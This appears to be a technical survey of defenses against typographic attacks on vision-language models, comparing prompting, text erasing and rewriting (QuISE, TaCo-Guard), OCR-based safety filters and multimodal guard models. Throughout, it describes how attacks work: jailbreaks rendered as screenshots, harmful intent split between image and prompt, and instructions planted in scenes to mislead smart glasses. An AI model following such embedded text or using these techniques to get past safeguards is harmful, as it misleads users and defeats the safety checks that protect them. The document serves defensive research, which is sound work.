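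A harm check also requires the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Guo and colleagues plotted the internal vectors of three VLMs and their underlying language models. Safe and unsafe typed instructions formed clearly separate groups, but the groups largely merged when the input included a picture. The plots suggest but don't prove that the models can't make the distinction, because a two-dimensional plot can hide real differences between vectors.

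Models follow instructions about what to write more reliably than instructions about what to ignore. InternVL2 added its apology every time, and writing a description helped LLaVA-1.5, but telling LLaVA-1.5 to ignore text had almost no effect until it also had a description to rely on. Results also vary with the wording and the model. In the DAVSP study, a hand-written safety instruction raised LLaVA-1.5-13B's resistance to FigStep by only 1.2 points, while AdaShield-A cut attack success by 60 points on a model of the same name and size.

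The premise that a defensive prompt will outweigh the text in an image has the least support. The prompt adds words to the input but removes nothing, so the language model still receives every image vector that carries the false label. The basic design of a VLM doesn't guarantee that the typed instruction will have more influence than that label. In Lu and colleagues' test, between 71% and 81% of the errors caused by attacks remained after Artifact-aware Prompting. The final answers alone can't show whether the inspection missed the false text or found it without changing the answer. By comparing each inspection report with the answer that followed, a developer could distinguish the two and decide whether to improve the detection or stop relying on instructions.

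Prompting a model to block harmful requests written in images is easier than prompting it to ignore misleading labels. To name a mislabeled mug correctly, the model has to discount the word and still use the rest of the picture. It can block a harmful request just by refusing, so a prompt can work by making refusal more likely for every input. A model prompted with AdaShield-S can therefore block nearly all the attacks in a benchmark and still refuse to caption a harmless photograph.

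## Erasing, masking and rewriting text before the model sees it

A defensive prompt leaves the false label in the picture, so the VLM still receives the image vectors that carry it. A developer can instead edit the picture so that the label never reaches the encoder. Like a prompt, this works with a commercial VLM whose internals are closed. But editing can destroy information, because if a program paints over a road sign, the model can't read it.

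### Finding, choosing and treating text

Editing takes three steps. OCR software finds the regions that contain text, then a rule or another model chooses which to edit. Finally, a program blurs the chosen regions, fills them with a plain color, replaces the words, or inpaints the regions, which means filling them with content that a neural network predicts from the surroundings.

If OCR misses text, later steps leave it readable. If OCR outlines text too tightly, the edges of letters remain, and if the outline is too loose, part of the object is removed. In *Masking Is Not Enough*, Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the same pipeline for privacy, to remove patients' names and record numbers from medical images. They enlarged each region slightly to cover the edges of the letters, and they acknowledge that identifiers OCR misses remain visible.

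As a check on the masking, two OCR programs recovered 38% and 41% of the identifiers' words from untouched images and less than 0.1% after masking. The programs missed most of these words even in the untouched images, so the result after masking doesn't rule out that a VLM could still read some of them.

The second step determines how much accurate text remains. Shrestha and colleagues removed only strings that matched a list of identifiers, because medical images also carry labels that a model needs. They had this list because they had added the identifiers themselves. Someone defending against typographic attacks has no such list and has to guess which text is false.

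Each treatment in the third step has its own cost.

| Treatment | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Blur | Light blur leaves the words readable, and heavy blur also smears the object behind them |
| Plain fill | The patch hides whatever the text covered or surrounded |
| Inpainting | The network invents a surface, or leaves traces of the letters |
| Replacement | The new words may mislead the model too |

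Inpainting can damage parts of a picture that had no text and leave traces of the text it removes. *PERT* (2021), a method for removing text from photographs, was designed to fix both faults in earlier programs. Both still appear in an example from *MFVSR* (2026), a benchmark for removing subtitles from video. One program left visible letters, another left a smooth band where the text had been, and programs that generate new content changed the shape of the clouds. The benchmark's examples are ones where the programs differed most, so they don't show how often these faults occur.

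Inpainting may not be much better than covering text with a black box. Shrestha and colleagues tested medical VLMs on images with patient identifiers removed, leaving the questions unchanged. The models answered 61.7% of yes/no questions correctly when black boxes covered the identifiers and 64.0% when inpainting replaced them. But when two language models graded the answers, the two treatments' scores differed by only about 0.1 points. A black box over a label stuck to an object could do more harm than one over a patient's name.

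Some defenses skip the first two steps and regenerate the whole picture. They target attacks that make tiny changes to pixels and contain no text for OCR to find. Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *AVERT* that regeneration can erase fine text throughout the picture, including text nobody has tampered with.

### Changing how text looks or what it means

Before they designed QuISE, Lu and colleagues tested which kinds of edit weaken an attack. They took 600 attacked picture–question pairs, 200 each from SCAM, SceneTAP and the self-generated attacks, and edited only the inserted text. Five edits kept the words but changed their appearance through blur, lower contrast, a new font, a slight rotation or a smaller size. The other five changed or removed the meaning by replacing the text with a vague word such as "object", meaningless letters or scattered symbols, or by erasing it with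 inpainting or a plain fill. Two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and LLaVA-OneVision 8B, answered each pair's question about every version of its picture.

| Version of the picture | Average accuracy (%) | Share of the attack's damage undone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 57.08 | 0 |
| Appearance of the text changed | 64.64 | 24 |
| Meaning of the text changed or removed | 86.57 | 93 |
| Clean | 88.92 | 100 |

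A VLM that can still read the false word is likely to give the wrong answer, however the word looks. The appearance edits were mild, which probably explains why blur looks weak here but worked well in *Dyslexify*, which blurred the text heavily. Balakrishnan and colleagues found the same pattern with rendered requests, where moderate blur left most attacks working and heavy blur made them much less successful. Heavy blur removes the meaning as well as the appearance, so it belongs with the second group of edits. It also left little for a defense inside CLIP to add. When *Dyslexify* combined blurring with switching off attention heads, average accuracy on attacked pictures was about half a point lower than with blurring alone.

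The 86.57% figure is an average that includes results from erasing the text, so it doesn't show that rewriting is better than erasing. The conditions were also favorable, because Lu and colleagues located the inserted text by comparing each attacked picture with its clean original, which a defense never has in actual use.

In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues tested which words make safe replacements. They sorted candidate words by whether each was relevant to the question and whether it fit the picture. In the invented examples below, the picture shows a mug on a wooden table with a note that reads "clock", and the question is "What is this object?"

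| New text on the note | Relevant to the question | Fits the picture |
|---|---|---|
| "cup" | Yes | Yes |
| "lamp" | Yes | No |
| "wood" | No | Yes |
| "theory" | No | No |

On 1,810 pairs from SCAM and SceneTAP, replacement words relevant to the question gave higher accuracy when they also fitted the picture, by 10.28 points on Qwen2.5-VL and 11.66 on LLaVA-OneVision. This is unsurprising, because if the picture shows a cup, "cup" is a hint while "lamp" is another misleading label. When the words were irrelevant to the question, it hardly mattered whether they fitted the picture. Words irrelevant to both protected best, raising accuracy above that on attacked pictures by 8.40 and 6.02 points, respectively.

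### How QuISE edits a picture

QuISE treats every picture the same way, without first deciding whether someone has attacked it:

1. The VLM answers the question about the original picture. This answer, y₀, serves as a fallback.
2. The VLM lists the text it can read, and OCR software supplies the location of each piece.
3. Given the question and any answer options, the VLM selects the pieces that could influence its answer.
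4. An inpainting program removes the selected text.
5. The system draws up a shortlist from a fixed pool of abstract words, leaving out any that overlap with the original text, the question or the answer options. The VLM looks at the inpainted picture and rejects every word that might be relevant to the picture or the question.
6. For each piece of text, the system picks two of the remaining words with different meanings. A text-editing program makes two new pictures, each with one of the words in place of the original.
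7. The VLM answers the question about both new pictures, giving y₁ and y₂.

The final answer ŷ follows this rule:

$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} y_1 & \text{if both edited pictures give the same valid answer} \\ y_0 & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

An answer is valid if it has the form the task requires and is neither empty nor a refusal. QuISE also returns y₀ if it finds no text, if the VLM selects none, or if any step fails.

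Suppose the two replacement words are "theory" and "custom". The first picture is the mug with its false note, and the second is a door with a correct "exit" sign.

| | Mislabeled mug | Honest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is this object? | What does the sign say? |
| y₀, original picture | clock | exit |
| y₁, with "theory" | mug | theory |
| y₂, with "custom" | mug | custom |
| Do y₁ and y₂ agree? | Yes | No |
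| Final answer | mug | exit |

The two edits test whether the answer comes from the object or the text. An answer based on the object stays the same when the text is replaced, but if the answer changes with the text, QuISE keeps the original answer. This also works when the user asks what the note on the mug says, because the edited images give "theory" and "custom", so QuISE correctly returns the original answer, "clock". QuISE can therefore read text selectively without a separate step to classify questions.

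The test fails when the model gives the same wrong answer both times the text is replaced. Suppose a lit shop has a sign that reads "closed", and the user asks whether the shop is open. When the sign reads "theory" or "custom" instead, the model may infer from the lights that the shop is open and answer "yes" both times, so QuISE would replace a correct "no" with a wrong "yes". This is more likely for questions with few possible answers, because two guesses then agree more often.

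Nguyen and colleagues' method, AVERT, uses a similar idea against attacks made of pixel changes. It identifies unusual directions in the model's internal vectors and checks how much less likely the answer becomes without them. It also checks whether the answer remains likely when the question is replaced with an unrelated one. AVERT generates a new answer only if either check flags the original, which happened for 99.5% of successful attacks and 5.2% of clean answers in the data used to develop it. Unlike QuISE, which needs only the model's answers, AVERT needs access to the model's internals.

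### Results on attacked pictures

The table gives accuracy in percent, first without and then with QuISE, on three of the test sets and on all 8,558 attacked inputs.

| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | Self-generated | All | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7, 98.6 | 71.9, 89.5 | 17.1, 63.7 | 46.8, 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9, 98.7 | 72.3, 92.7 | 11.3, 54.2 | 43.8, 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
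| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7, 95.6 | 59.3, 87.3 | 4.5, 39.2 | 33.2, 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1, 99.7 | 86.8, 92.4 | 54.8, 76.7 | 72.7, 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

QuISE corrects between two thirds and three quarters of the errors the attacks cause, and it turns at most about 1% of right answers into wrong ones. Overall accuracy is 14 to 27 points higher than with Artifact-aware Prompting, the two-step inspection prompt. Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify had recovery rates of 39.3% and 57.9% on the same pictures, but they were protecting CLIP classifiers, so the results are only roughly comparable.

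The harm rate is low enough that even GPT-4.1-mini, which already gets 99.1% of the handwritten labels right, gains about half a point.

InternVL3.5 reaches only 39.2% on the self-generated attacks, but much of the shortfall comes from the model rather than the defense. The published rates imply that it also got at least about 2,000 of the 8,558 questions wrong on the clean pictures, and removing the false text can't be expected to correct those errors.

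### Why one edit is not enough

On clean pictures whose text the model must read, the agreement rule makes a large difference. Lu and colleagues compared four versions of the rule on Qwen2.5-VL. All figures are percentages.

| Rule | Accuracy under attack | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One edit, always accepted if valid | 79.38 | 76.48 | 0.94 | 40.46 |
| Two edits, both must agree (QuISE) | 78.00 | 73.85 | 0.80 | 80.49 |
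| Three edits, two must agree | 79.47 | 76.70 | 0.92 | 76.21 |
| Three edits, all must agree | 77.37 | 72.43 | 0.72 | 83.24 |

With a single edit, the model reads "theory" on the exit sign, and the system has no second answer to check this against. Adding a second edit raises retention from 40.46% to 80.49% but lowers accuracy under attack by 1.38 points. Requiring three answers to agree adds less than 3 points of retention and takes another edited picture and another model call.

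Erasing the selected text protects slightly better than QuISE but damages reading far more. Lu and colleagues tested this as Localized Deletion, which selects text the same way QuISE does and then removes it. On the three open models, QuISE's accuracy under attack was 0.9 to 2.5 points lower than deletion's, but its retention was 37 to 42 points higher. Deletion's retention on Qwen2.5-VL was therefore roughly 40%, about the same as for a single replacement. This suggests that replacing text instead of erasing it seems to do little by itself to preserve reading. Replacement is useful because a program can replace a word in two different ways and compare the answers, whereas erasing it twice produces the same picture.

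A retention of 80% is still a substantial loss for an assistant that people use to read menus and forms. Every user bears that loss, but only those who encounter an attack benefit. QuISE does much better when the question doesn't depend on text. In 9,006 predictions by the three open models on clean pictures of aircraft, food and ImageNet objects, it never turned a right answer into a wrong one. Many of these pictures presumably contain little text, so QuISE often has nothing to edit.

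### What the extra steps cost

An undefended VLM answers with one call. The call counts below follow from the steps of QuISE, assuming the model judges the whole shortlist of replacement words in a single call.

| Picture | Calls to the VLM | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| No text found | 2 | Answer, list text |
| Text found, none selected | 3 | Answer, list text, select text |
| Text edited | 6 | Answer, list text, select text, judge words, answer twice more |

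QuISE makes at least six VLM calls. The number rises quickly on a cluttered picture if the VLM judges each piece of text or each candidate word separately. It also rises when fewer than two words pass, because QuISE then tries a second shortlist. Besides these calls, QuISE runs OCR once, inpaints once and draws new text twice. A developer could avoid one call by asking for y₀ only when the answers from the edited images disagree.

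This may be acceptable for checking product photographs overnight, but it is harder to justify for a robot or smart glasses, whose user is waiting for an answer and may be walking toward the object in the picture. Blurring all text that OCR finds needs only one call to the VLM, but it removes accurate signs along with false labels.

QuISE also depends on short answers that a program can compare. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an embedded instruction, the two edited pages will probably produce summaries that differ in wording. A strict comparison would then return y₀, the unprotected answer, which the instruction may have hijacked. If the request itself is written in the image, replacing the text removes it. The edited images are then unlikely to produce matching answers to the request, so QuISE would again return y₀. Lu and colleagues tested neither case.

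### TaCo-Guard and wearable cameras

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Devil in the Lens*, designed TaCo-Guard to protect smart glasses from instructions embedded in the scene. Someone who can't see well might ask the glasses whether the path ahead is safe, and a stranger's text could make the VLM give the wrong answer. Telling the model to ignore text would also make it miss the exit signs and warnings that this person needs.

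TaCo-Guard finds text with OCR, and a separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores each piece from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to act as a hostile instruction. The system blurs every region that scores above 0.7 and sends the result to the VLM. In a hypothetical image where an ordinary exit sign scores 0.1 and a planted command scores 0.9, the system would blur only the command. The method depends on a clear gap between the scores of harmless and hostile text.

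Li and colleagues tested it on 12 VLMs, using photographs of printed text that they took in real rooms with smart glasses. The table shows the published attack success rates, averaged over the 12 models.

| What the attack tries to cause | Success without defense (%) | Success with TaCo-Guard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to do the task | 33.6 | 3.5 |
| Wrong directions | 37.2 | 3.4 |
| False judgment that a path is safe | 49.3 | 8.0 |
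| Biased description of a person | 25.0 | 2.9 |
| Slanted account of an event | 12.1 | 2.2 |
| Offensive language | 6.9 | 0.0 |

With the filter, the average attack success rate over all six tasks fell from 27.3% to 3.3%. For the most vulnerable model, Qwen3-VL 235B, the rate on judging whether a path is safe fell from 100% to 15.3%. A blind user still couldn't rely on glasses that fail about one time in seven under attack. In two cases the filter did little or nothing. The rate stayed at 7.6% for biased descriptions by Qwen3-VL 30B and fell only from 19.2% to 15.3% for slanted accounts by Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Most of the rates are multiples of 1/26, which suggests about 26 pictures per task, so a single picture would move a model's rate by almost 4 points.

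These rates measure whether the attacker's goal was met, not whether the wearer got a useful answer. Li and colleagues argue that the loss is limited because the filter blurs only risky text, but they concede that overly aggressive blurring could remove useful information. Honest signs are often commands, such as "Keep left" or "Do not enter", and a scorer designed to detect instructions could easily misclassify them as attacks. A test using such signs with no attacker present, scored like the reading questions in Lu and colleagues' study, would show buyers of these glasses how much reading accuracy the filter preserves.

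A scorer trained to spot hostile instructions is unlikely to flag a false statement, such as the word "iPod" on an apple, because the text gives no order. QuISE would probably select the word, because its VLM looks for text that could influence the answer, whether or not it sounds like a command.

Li and colleagues also tried using the blurred picture as a reference inside the VLM. They compared the image encoder's vectors for the original and blurred pictures, and where the two differed unusually, they moved the original vectors toward the blurred ones instead of replacing the text outright. This is meant to preserve more of the picture than blurring does. In a preliminary test, it reduced the rate at which attacks caused wrong directions from 34.6% to 7.6% on Llama 3.2 11B and from 3.8% to zero on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. Blurring alone gave the same rates on both models, so any advantage from the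 extra step would have to show up on honest text.

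## Extracting text from images and passing it to a safety classifier

A safety filter decides whether the VLM should answer and leaves the image unchanged, so it doesn't remove accurate text along with false text, as editing the image does. It works best on requests rendered as images, because a classifier trained on typed text can recognize a harmful request once OCR has extracted the text. Developers can also use a filter to look for embedded instructions, but it does nothing about misleading labels, whose words are usually harmless.

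### From pixels to a decision

The pipeline has five stages:

1. A text detector outlines the regions of the image that seem to contain writing.
2. A recognizer turns each region into characters, and the software puts the pieces in reading order.
3. The system joins this text to the typed prompt and marks which words came from the image.
4. A classifier scores the whole for how likely it is to break the provider's rules.
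5. The system compares the score with its thresholds. It passes low-scoring requests to the VLM, blocks high-scoring ones, and may answer those in between with a warning.

Errors from OCR and the classifier add up. If OCR recovers the request from 90% of harmful images and the classifier flags 95% of the requests it receives, the pipeline catches about 86% of the harmful images.

When a request passes the filter, the VLM gets the original image and can read everything in it. The defense therefore interferes with legitimate reading only when the filter wrongly blocks a request. If it blocks 6% of clean reading questions, and those are no easier or harder than the rest, retention is 94%.

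The third stage matters because a request can be split between the image and the prompt. Suppose a classifier's only rule is not to help anyone spoil a surprise. A user uploads an invitation that reads "Surprise party for Maya, Saturday at 7" and types "Write Maya a friendly message with all the details." Neither the invitation nor the typed sentence breaks the rule on its own, so a system that checked them separately would pass both, and the VLM would spoil the surprise. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle images and text, includes harmful requests split this way.

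Joining the text doesn't help when part of the request is a picture without words. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes test prompts in which photographs replace some of the words. OCR extracts nothing from those photographs, so a text classifier receives a sentence with gaps.

### Screening screenshots for GPT-4V

GPT-4V was the version of GPT-4 that accepted images. Before releasing it, OpenAI turned a large set of known text jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, into screenshots. The company noted that searching typed prompts for signs of a jailbreak fails when the jailbreak is in an image. So in addition to checking the typed prompt, it used an OCR tool to extract text from uploaded images and calculated moderation scores for that text.

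On screenshots of requests that the model should refuse, the system reached OpenAI's internal target of a 100% refusal rate. This figure is for the trained model and the surrounding refusal system together, so it doesn't measure how much the OCR step contributed. The description of the OCR step doesn't mention scoring the image text and the typed text as one request. OpenAI did recognize that inputs can be harmless separately but harmful together, and it addressed this mainly by training the model on such combinations.

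### How much OCR adds

In *SoK*, which organizes research on attacks and defenses for multimodal models, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested OCR and a safety filter, separately and together, on 50 harmful requests from FigStep rendered as images. For MiniGPT-4, an open model, they ran the program EasyOCR on each image. For GPT-4o, they used a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to make the model read the text itself. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

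| Model | No defense | OCR | Filter | OCR and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 64 | 56 | 30 | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 24 | 8 | 14 |

OCR alone stopped only four more of the 50 attacks on each model, which is unsurprising because a transcript doesn't block anything by itself. It may help a model recognize a request it should refuse, but MiniGPT-4 also complied with 40% of the requests when they were typed as text.

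The filter helped more than OCR did. On GPT-4o, adding OCR to the filter seems to have worsened the results, but the difference is only three questions. The paper's main text reports a rate of about 8% for both models with the two defenses combined, which contradicts the 20% and 14% in its detailed results. It is also unclear whether the filter was a second model that checks the finished reply, as the main text describes, or a system prompt that lists topics to refuse, as the account of this experiment describes. Neither version sends the extracted text to a separate classifier, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about defenses that do.

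A text classifier can check a VLM's reply without OCR because the reply is always typed text. This works even if the request was in handwriting that no OCR program could decipher, but the system has to generate the reply before it can block it.

An experiment in *DefenSee* (2025) also suggests that text extraction adds little when other defenses are already in place. DefenSee analyzes an image with several modules, one of which extracts its readable text. On the images of text in MM-SafetyBench, attack success averaged 3.1% over 13 topics with all the modules and 2.9% without text extraction. Few attacks succeeded even without text extraction, so it had almost nothing left to prevent. Both figures were also measured by counting stock refusal phrases, the method that Guo and colleagues found unreliable.

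### Keyword lists and reasoning models

The classifier in the fourth stage can be as simple as a list of forbidden phrases. *MPIDetector* (Li and Li, 2026) compared such a list with general-purpose VLMs that reason about the image to detect embedded instructions, mostly ones aimed at browser agents. The reasoning detector has no separate OCR step. It gives a VLM the role of a security researcher and four worked examples, two harmless and two attacks. The VLM then examines the image step by step and labels it benign, suspicious or malicious. Li and Li counted "suspicious" as an alarm.

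| Detector | Attacks found (%) | Harmless images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EasyOCR and keyword list | 88.31 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98.91 | 0 |
| Doubao-seed-1.6-flash | 96.93 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 86.30 | 0 |

The best reasoning model's detection rate was about 10 percentage points higher than the keyword list's, but Qwen3-VL's was slightly lower. The models and the list were probably not tested on the same images. The models were tested on 2,000 attacks, while the list missed 58, which at its published detection rate of 88% implies a set of about 500. Li and Li say that most of the 58 had pixel noise that made the text hard for OCR to recognize, so the list may have detected more than 88% of clearly printed commands. Li and Li also acknowledge that the list did well because the test attacks contained the listed phrases, and that a synonym would get past it.

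The perfect record on harmless images is weak evidence that the defense avoids false alarms, because 1,000 of the 1,072 harmless images were photographs of yoga poses, which seldom contain any writing, let alone commands. Li and Li argue that a reasoning model would correctly pass a lecture slide that quotes an attack, while a keyword list would flag it. That is plausible, but a test made up mostly of yoga photographs can't confirm it.

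Their test on typed text better indicates how these detectors would treat documents. Its 120 harmless samples included comments, emails, captions and text from web pages. Gemini and Qwen3-VL each flagged 30 of them, or 25%. Doubao flagged none but missed 60 of the 210 attacks.

Sun and colleagues got an even worse result when they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether ordinary text messages contained injected instructions. It flagged 69% of the harmless ones. They attribute this to phrases such as "please call me", which are instructions but not attacks. Asking the model to look for tasks unrelated to the one at hand reduced the rate to 33%. DataSentinel, a detector trained for this purpose, flagged only 1% of the harmless messages and found every attack in the test. TaCo-Guard's scorer could have the same problem with harmless signs.

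### Guard models that see the picture

A guard model is a language model trained to label requests or replies as safe or unsafe. Newer ones accept images, so they can judge the picture, its text and the typed prompt together without a transcript. Researchers usually score them by F1, which combines precision P, the share of alarms that are right, with recall R, the share of harmful inputs that the guard flags:

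$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that Nvidia built by fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B, a small general VLM from Google. The paper compares the guard with Gemma itself and two of Meta's guards on VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, benchmarks whose requests depend on both image and text.

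| Model | VLGuard F1 | MM-SafetyBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 0.35 | 0.48 |

Nemotron's F1 of 0.71 could mean that it misses almost half of the attacks. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-UBench*, list every request in MM-SafetyBench as unsafe. If Nvidia's team used the benchmark unchanged, there could be no false alarms, so precision would be 1 and recall would be F1/(2 − F1), or 55% for Nemotron and 44% for Llama Guard 4.

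Gemma, which wasn't trained as a guard, did about as well as Llama Guard 4 on one collection and better on the other. Omni-UBench, which covers 15 general models and guards, likewise finds that sufficiently large general models moderate well without special training. It also finds that existing guards struggle with sophisticated jailbreaks and with harmful intent spread across different kinds of input.

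Two of its tests check whether guards give verdicts for the wrong reason. In the first, Wang and colleagues replaced inputs with empty placeholders, such as a blank image. In the second, they paired harmless images with typed instructions that resemble those in known jailbreaks. All the inputs were safe, but the guards still flagged a substantial number of them. A guard that reacts to phrasing could block a request for help with the steps in a photographed recipe.

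The text and picture in an image are hard to judge together, even without a typed prompt. *SingGuard* (2026) tested guards on images alone, and hateful memes were the hardest category, with no model scoring above 0.87. A meme's caption may seem harmless until the reader connects it to the person in the picture. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.65 on memes but only 0.0025 on photographs of weapons, so a guard that accepts images may still not recognize what they show.

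Guards can also check the VLM's reply. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that the larger version of its guard had an average F1 of 0.75 on replies in text conversations and 0.71 on replies in conversations with images. Some developers check both inputs and outputs. OpenAI says its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.0, uses a multimodal model trained to reason about content policies. The model checks all text and image input, then the finished picture before the user sees it, and either check can block the result.

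### A hundred harmful images in a million

Even a filter that catches 95% of harmful images and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones can be wrong about most of the images it flags, if harmful images are rare. Suppose a service receives a million images a day, of which 100 are harmful. The filter would catch 95 of these, but it would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless images. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 flags would be correct.

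In general, if a share π of all images is harmful, and the filter has recall r and a false-positive rate f (the share of harmless images that it flags), then

$$\text{Share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

When π is tiny, the false-positive rate largely determines the result. Raising recall from 95% to 100% would add only five correct alarms a day. In the next table, recall stays at 95% and the false-positive rate varies.

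| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 59,994 | 0.16% |
| 1.5% | 14,999 | 0.63% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Singh and colleagues found that on DocVQA, a collection of questions about scanned documents, Nemotron flagged 6.0% of harmless inputs and Llama Guard 4 flagged 1.5%. On MMMU, a collection of college-level questions with pictures, Nemotron flagged fewer than Llama Guard 4, at 3.0% and 6.1%. Both flagged only 0.1% of AI2D's school science diagrams. A single average would hide these differences, which matter because the right guard for a service depends on what its users upload.

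Nvidia's team suggests that Nemotron flags documents because they resemble private information, even though its training data included harmless documents and charts to prevent this. A retention of about 94% on documents is still better than the 80% that QuISE achieved by rewriting text, although Lu and colleagues measured the 80% on photographs rather than scans.

False alarms probably affect people who work with sensitive subjects the most. A medication chart lists drugs and doses, a police report describes a crime, and a security bulletin explains how an attack works. Suppose that 10,000 of the million images are documents of this kind and that the filter flags 20% of them. The overall false-positive rate can still be 1% if the filter flags about 0.8% of the other images. A nurse who uploads ten charts a day would then have an 89% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 8% for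 someone who uploads ten ordinary pictures. If the service lowers its threshold to catch more harmful requests, users like the nurse will be the first to notice the additional false alarms.

Because so few alarms are correct, blocking every flagged request is hard to justify unless the possible harm is severe. Human review is also labor-intensive, since checking one day's alarms at 30 seconds per image would take 84 hours.

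Another option is a slower automatic check, which would have to process only about 1% of the traffic. If it caught 90% of the harmful images it received and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 186 alarms would be left, and 46% of them would be correct. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both models may wrongly flag the same medication chart. Having the second check reason for longer may not be enough. On a set of custom rules, Nemotron's mode that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict raised F1 for tax from 0.86 to 0.89 but lowered it for safety from 0.91 to 0.86.

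Small test sets can't show that a filter is good enough for this kind of traffic. If a detector flags none of 1,072 harmless images, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.28%, at 95% confidence. That rate would mean 2,800 false alarms a day, even if the test images were typical of what people upload. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless images with no false alarms.

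### Separate OCR or the model's own transcript

A developer can get a transcript for the classifier by running an OCR program or by asking the VLM to write down the text it sees. An OCR program only outputs characters, so it can't follow instructions in the image, whereas a VLM might follow them instead of transcribing them. Sun and colleagues estimate that OCR takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds per image, compared with 1 to 3 seconds for a filter that uses a language model.

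The main argument for extracting text with the VLM is that the transcript should match what the answering model can read. If the VLM can read a handwritten note that the OCR program can't, the classifier never receives the request that the VLM will answer, and an attacker can look for such mismatches. But a VLM's transcript isn't a reliable record of what it has read. People who tested GPT-4V for OpenAI found that it sometimes missed characters or merged two neighboring pieces of text into a term that didn't exist. A VLM may also summarize text instead of copying it. The results from Sun and colleagues don't settle which method is better, because they used EasyOCR with one model and had another model read the text itself.

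For rendered requests, an image-capable guard avoids the choice. It is also fast. Nemotron took 76 milliseconds to judge an image with its prompt when handling one request at a time on a data-center graphics processor. But a guard may misread the image too, and its verdict doesn't include a transcript. Without one, a user whose medication chart is flagged can't find out which words caused the flag, and a reviewer has to read the whole image. Running OCR only on flagged images, about 1% of the traffic, would supply the transcript.

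## Why refusals learned on typed text carry over unevenly to images of text

A VLM can also refuse harmful requests without a separate filter. It usually learns to refuse from typed text, and how well this carries over to images varies widely between models. *MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared typed harmful requests with versions that split the same intent between a picture and typed text. LLaVA-1.5 refused 41.6% of the typed requests and 0.6% of the split versions, while GPT-5.4-mini refused 83.0% and 57.0%. But *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put whole requests into images, and Qwen3.5-9B refused all of them.

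### Two meanings of "modality gap"

Balakrishnan and colleagues use "modality gap" for a difference in behavior. For refusals, it is

$$G = R_{\text{typed}} - R_{\text{image}}$$

where R is the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses in each form. A positive gap is a weakness against rendered requests, although a reluctance to act on words in images could help against embedded instructions.

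Other researchers use the same term for the distance between image vectors and text vectors inside a model, but this distance doesn't determine whether refusals carry over. Suppose a model's internal vector has two numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first exceeds 5. It refuses a typed request whose vector is (7, 0). If an image of that request has the vector (7, 20), the model refuses it too, even though the two vectors are 20 apart. If the image's vector is (4, 0) instead, the model answers it, even though the vectors are only 3 apart.

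*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. The study paired one harmful picture with two typed prompts that had the same intent, one openly harmful and one innocent-sounding. The models represented the two inputs as close in meaning but far apart along the direction associated with refusal.

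### Three explanations and their predictions

When a model complies with a harmful request shown in an image, it may have read the words without its safety features responding to them. It may also have read the text too poorly to recognize the harm, or training on images may have weakened its refusals in general, including those for typed requests.

| Explanation | Typed harmful requests | Harmless tasks written in images | Replies to rendered requests it doesn't refuse |
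|---|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive safety features | Refuses | Does them well | Harmful and on topic |
| Poor reading | Refuses | Does them badly | Vague or off topic |
| Weakened refusal | Often answers | Does them well | Harmful and on topic |

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same model. Poor reading is a limited explanation, because a model that can't read a request can't give a useful answer to it either. It can account for a harmful answer only if the model understood enough of the request to help but not enough to recognize the danger.

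### Why the typed question matters

Li and colleagues built their test from 472 harmful requests that at least eight of their ten VLMs refused when typed. For each request, they paired eight image conditions with three kinds of typed question. The image conditions were no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a harmful picture, and the request itself in three styles of lettering. The typed question was the harmful request, a harmless question unrelated to the image, or a neutral template that asked about the activity in the image. GPT-4o judged whether each reply was a refusal.

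The table gives refusal rates in percent. In the last two columns, only the image contains the harmful request, in standard lettering.

| Model | Typed request | Typed request and blank image | Image with neutral template | Image with unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 78.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 95.1 | 42.9 |
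| Qwen3-VL 32B | 97.8 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 54.5 |
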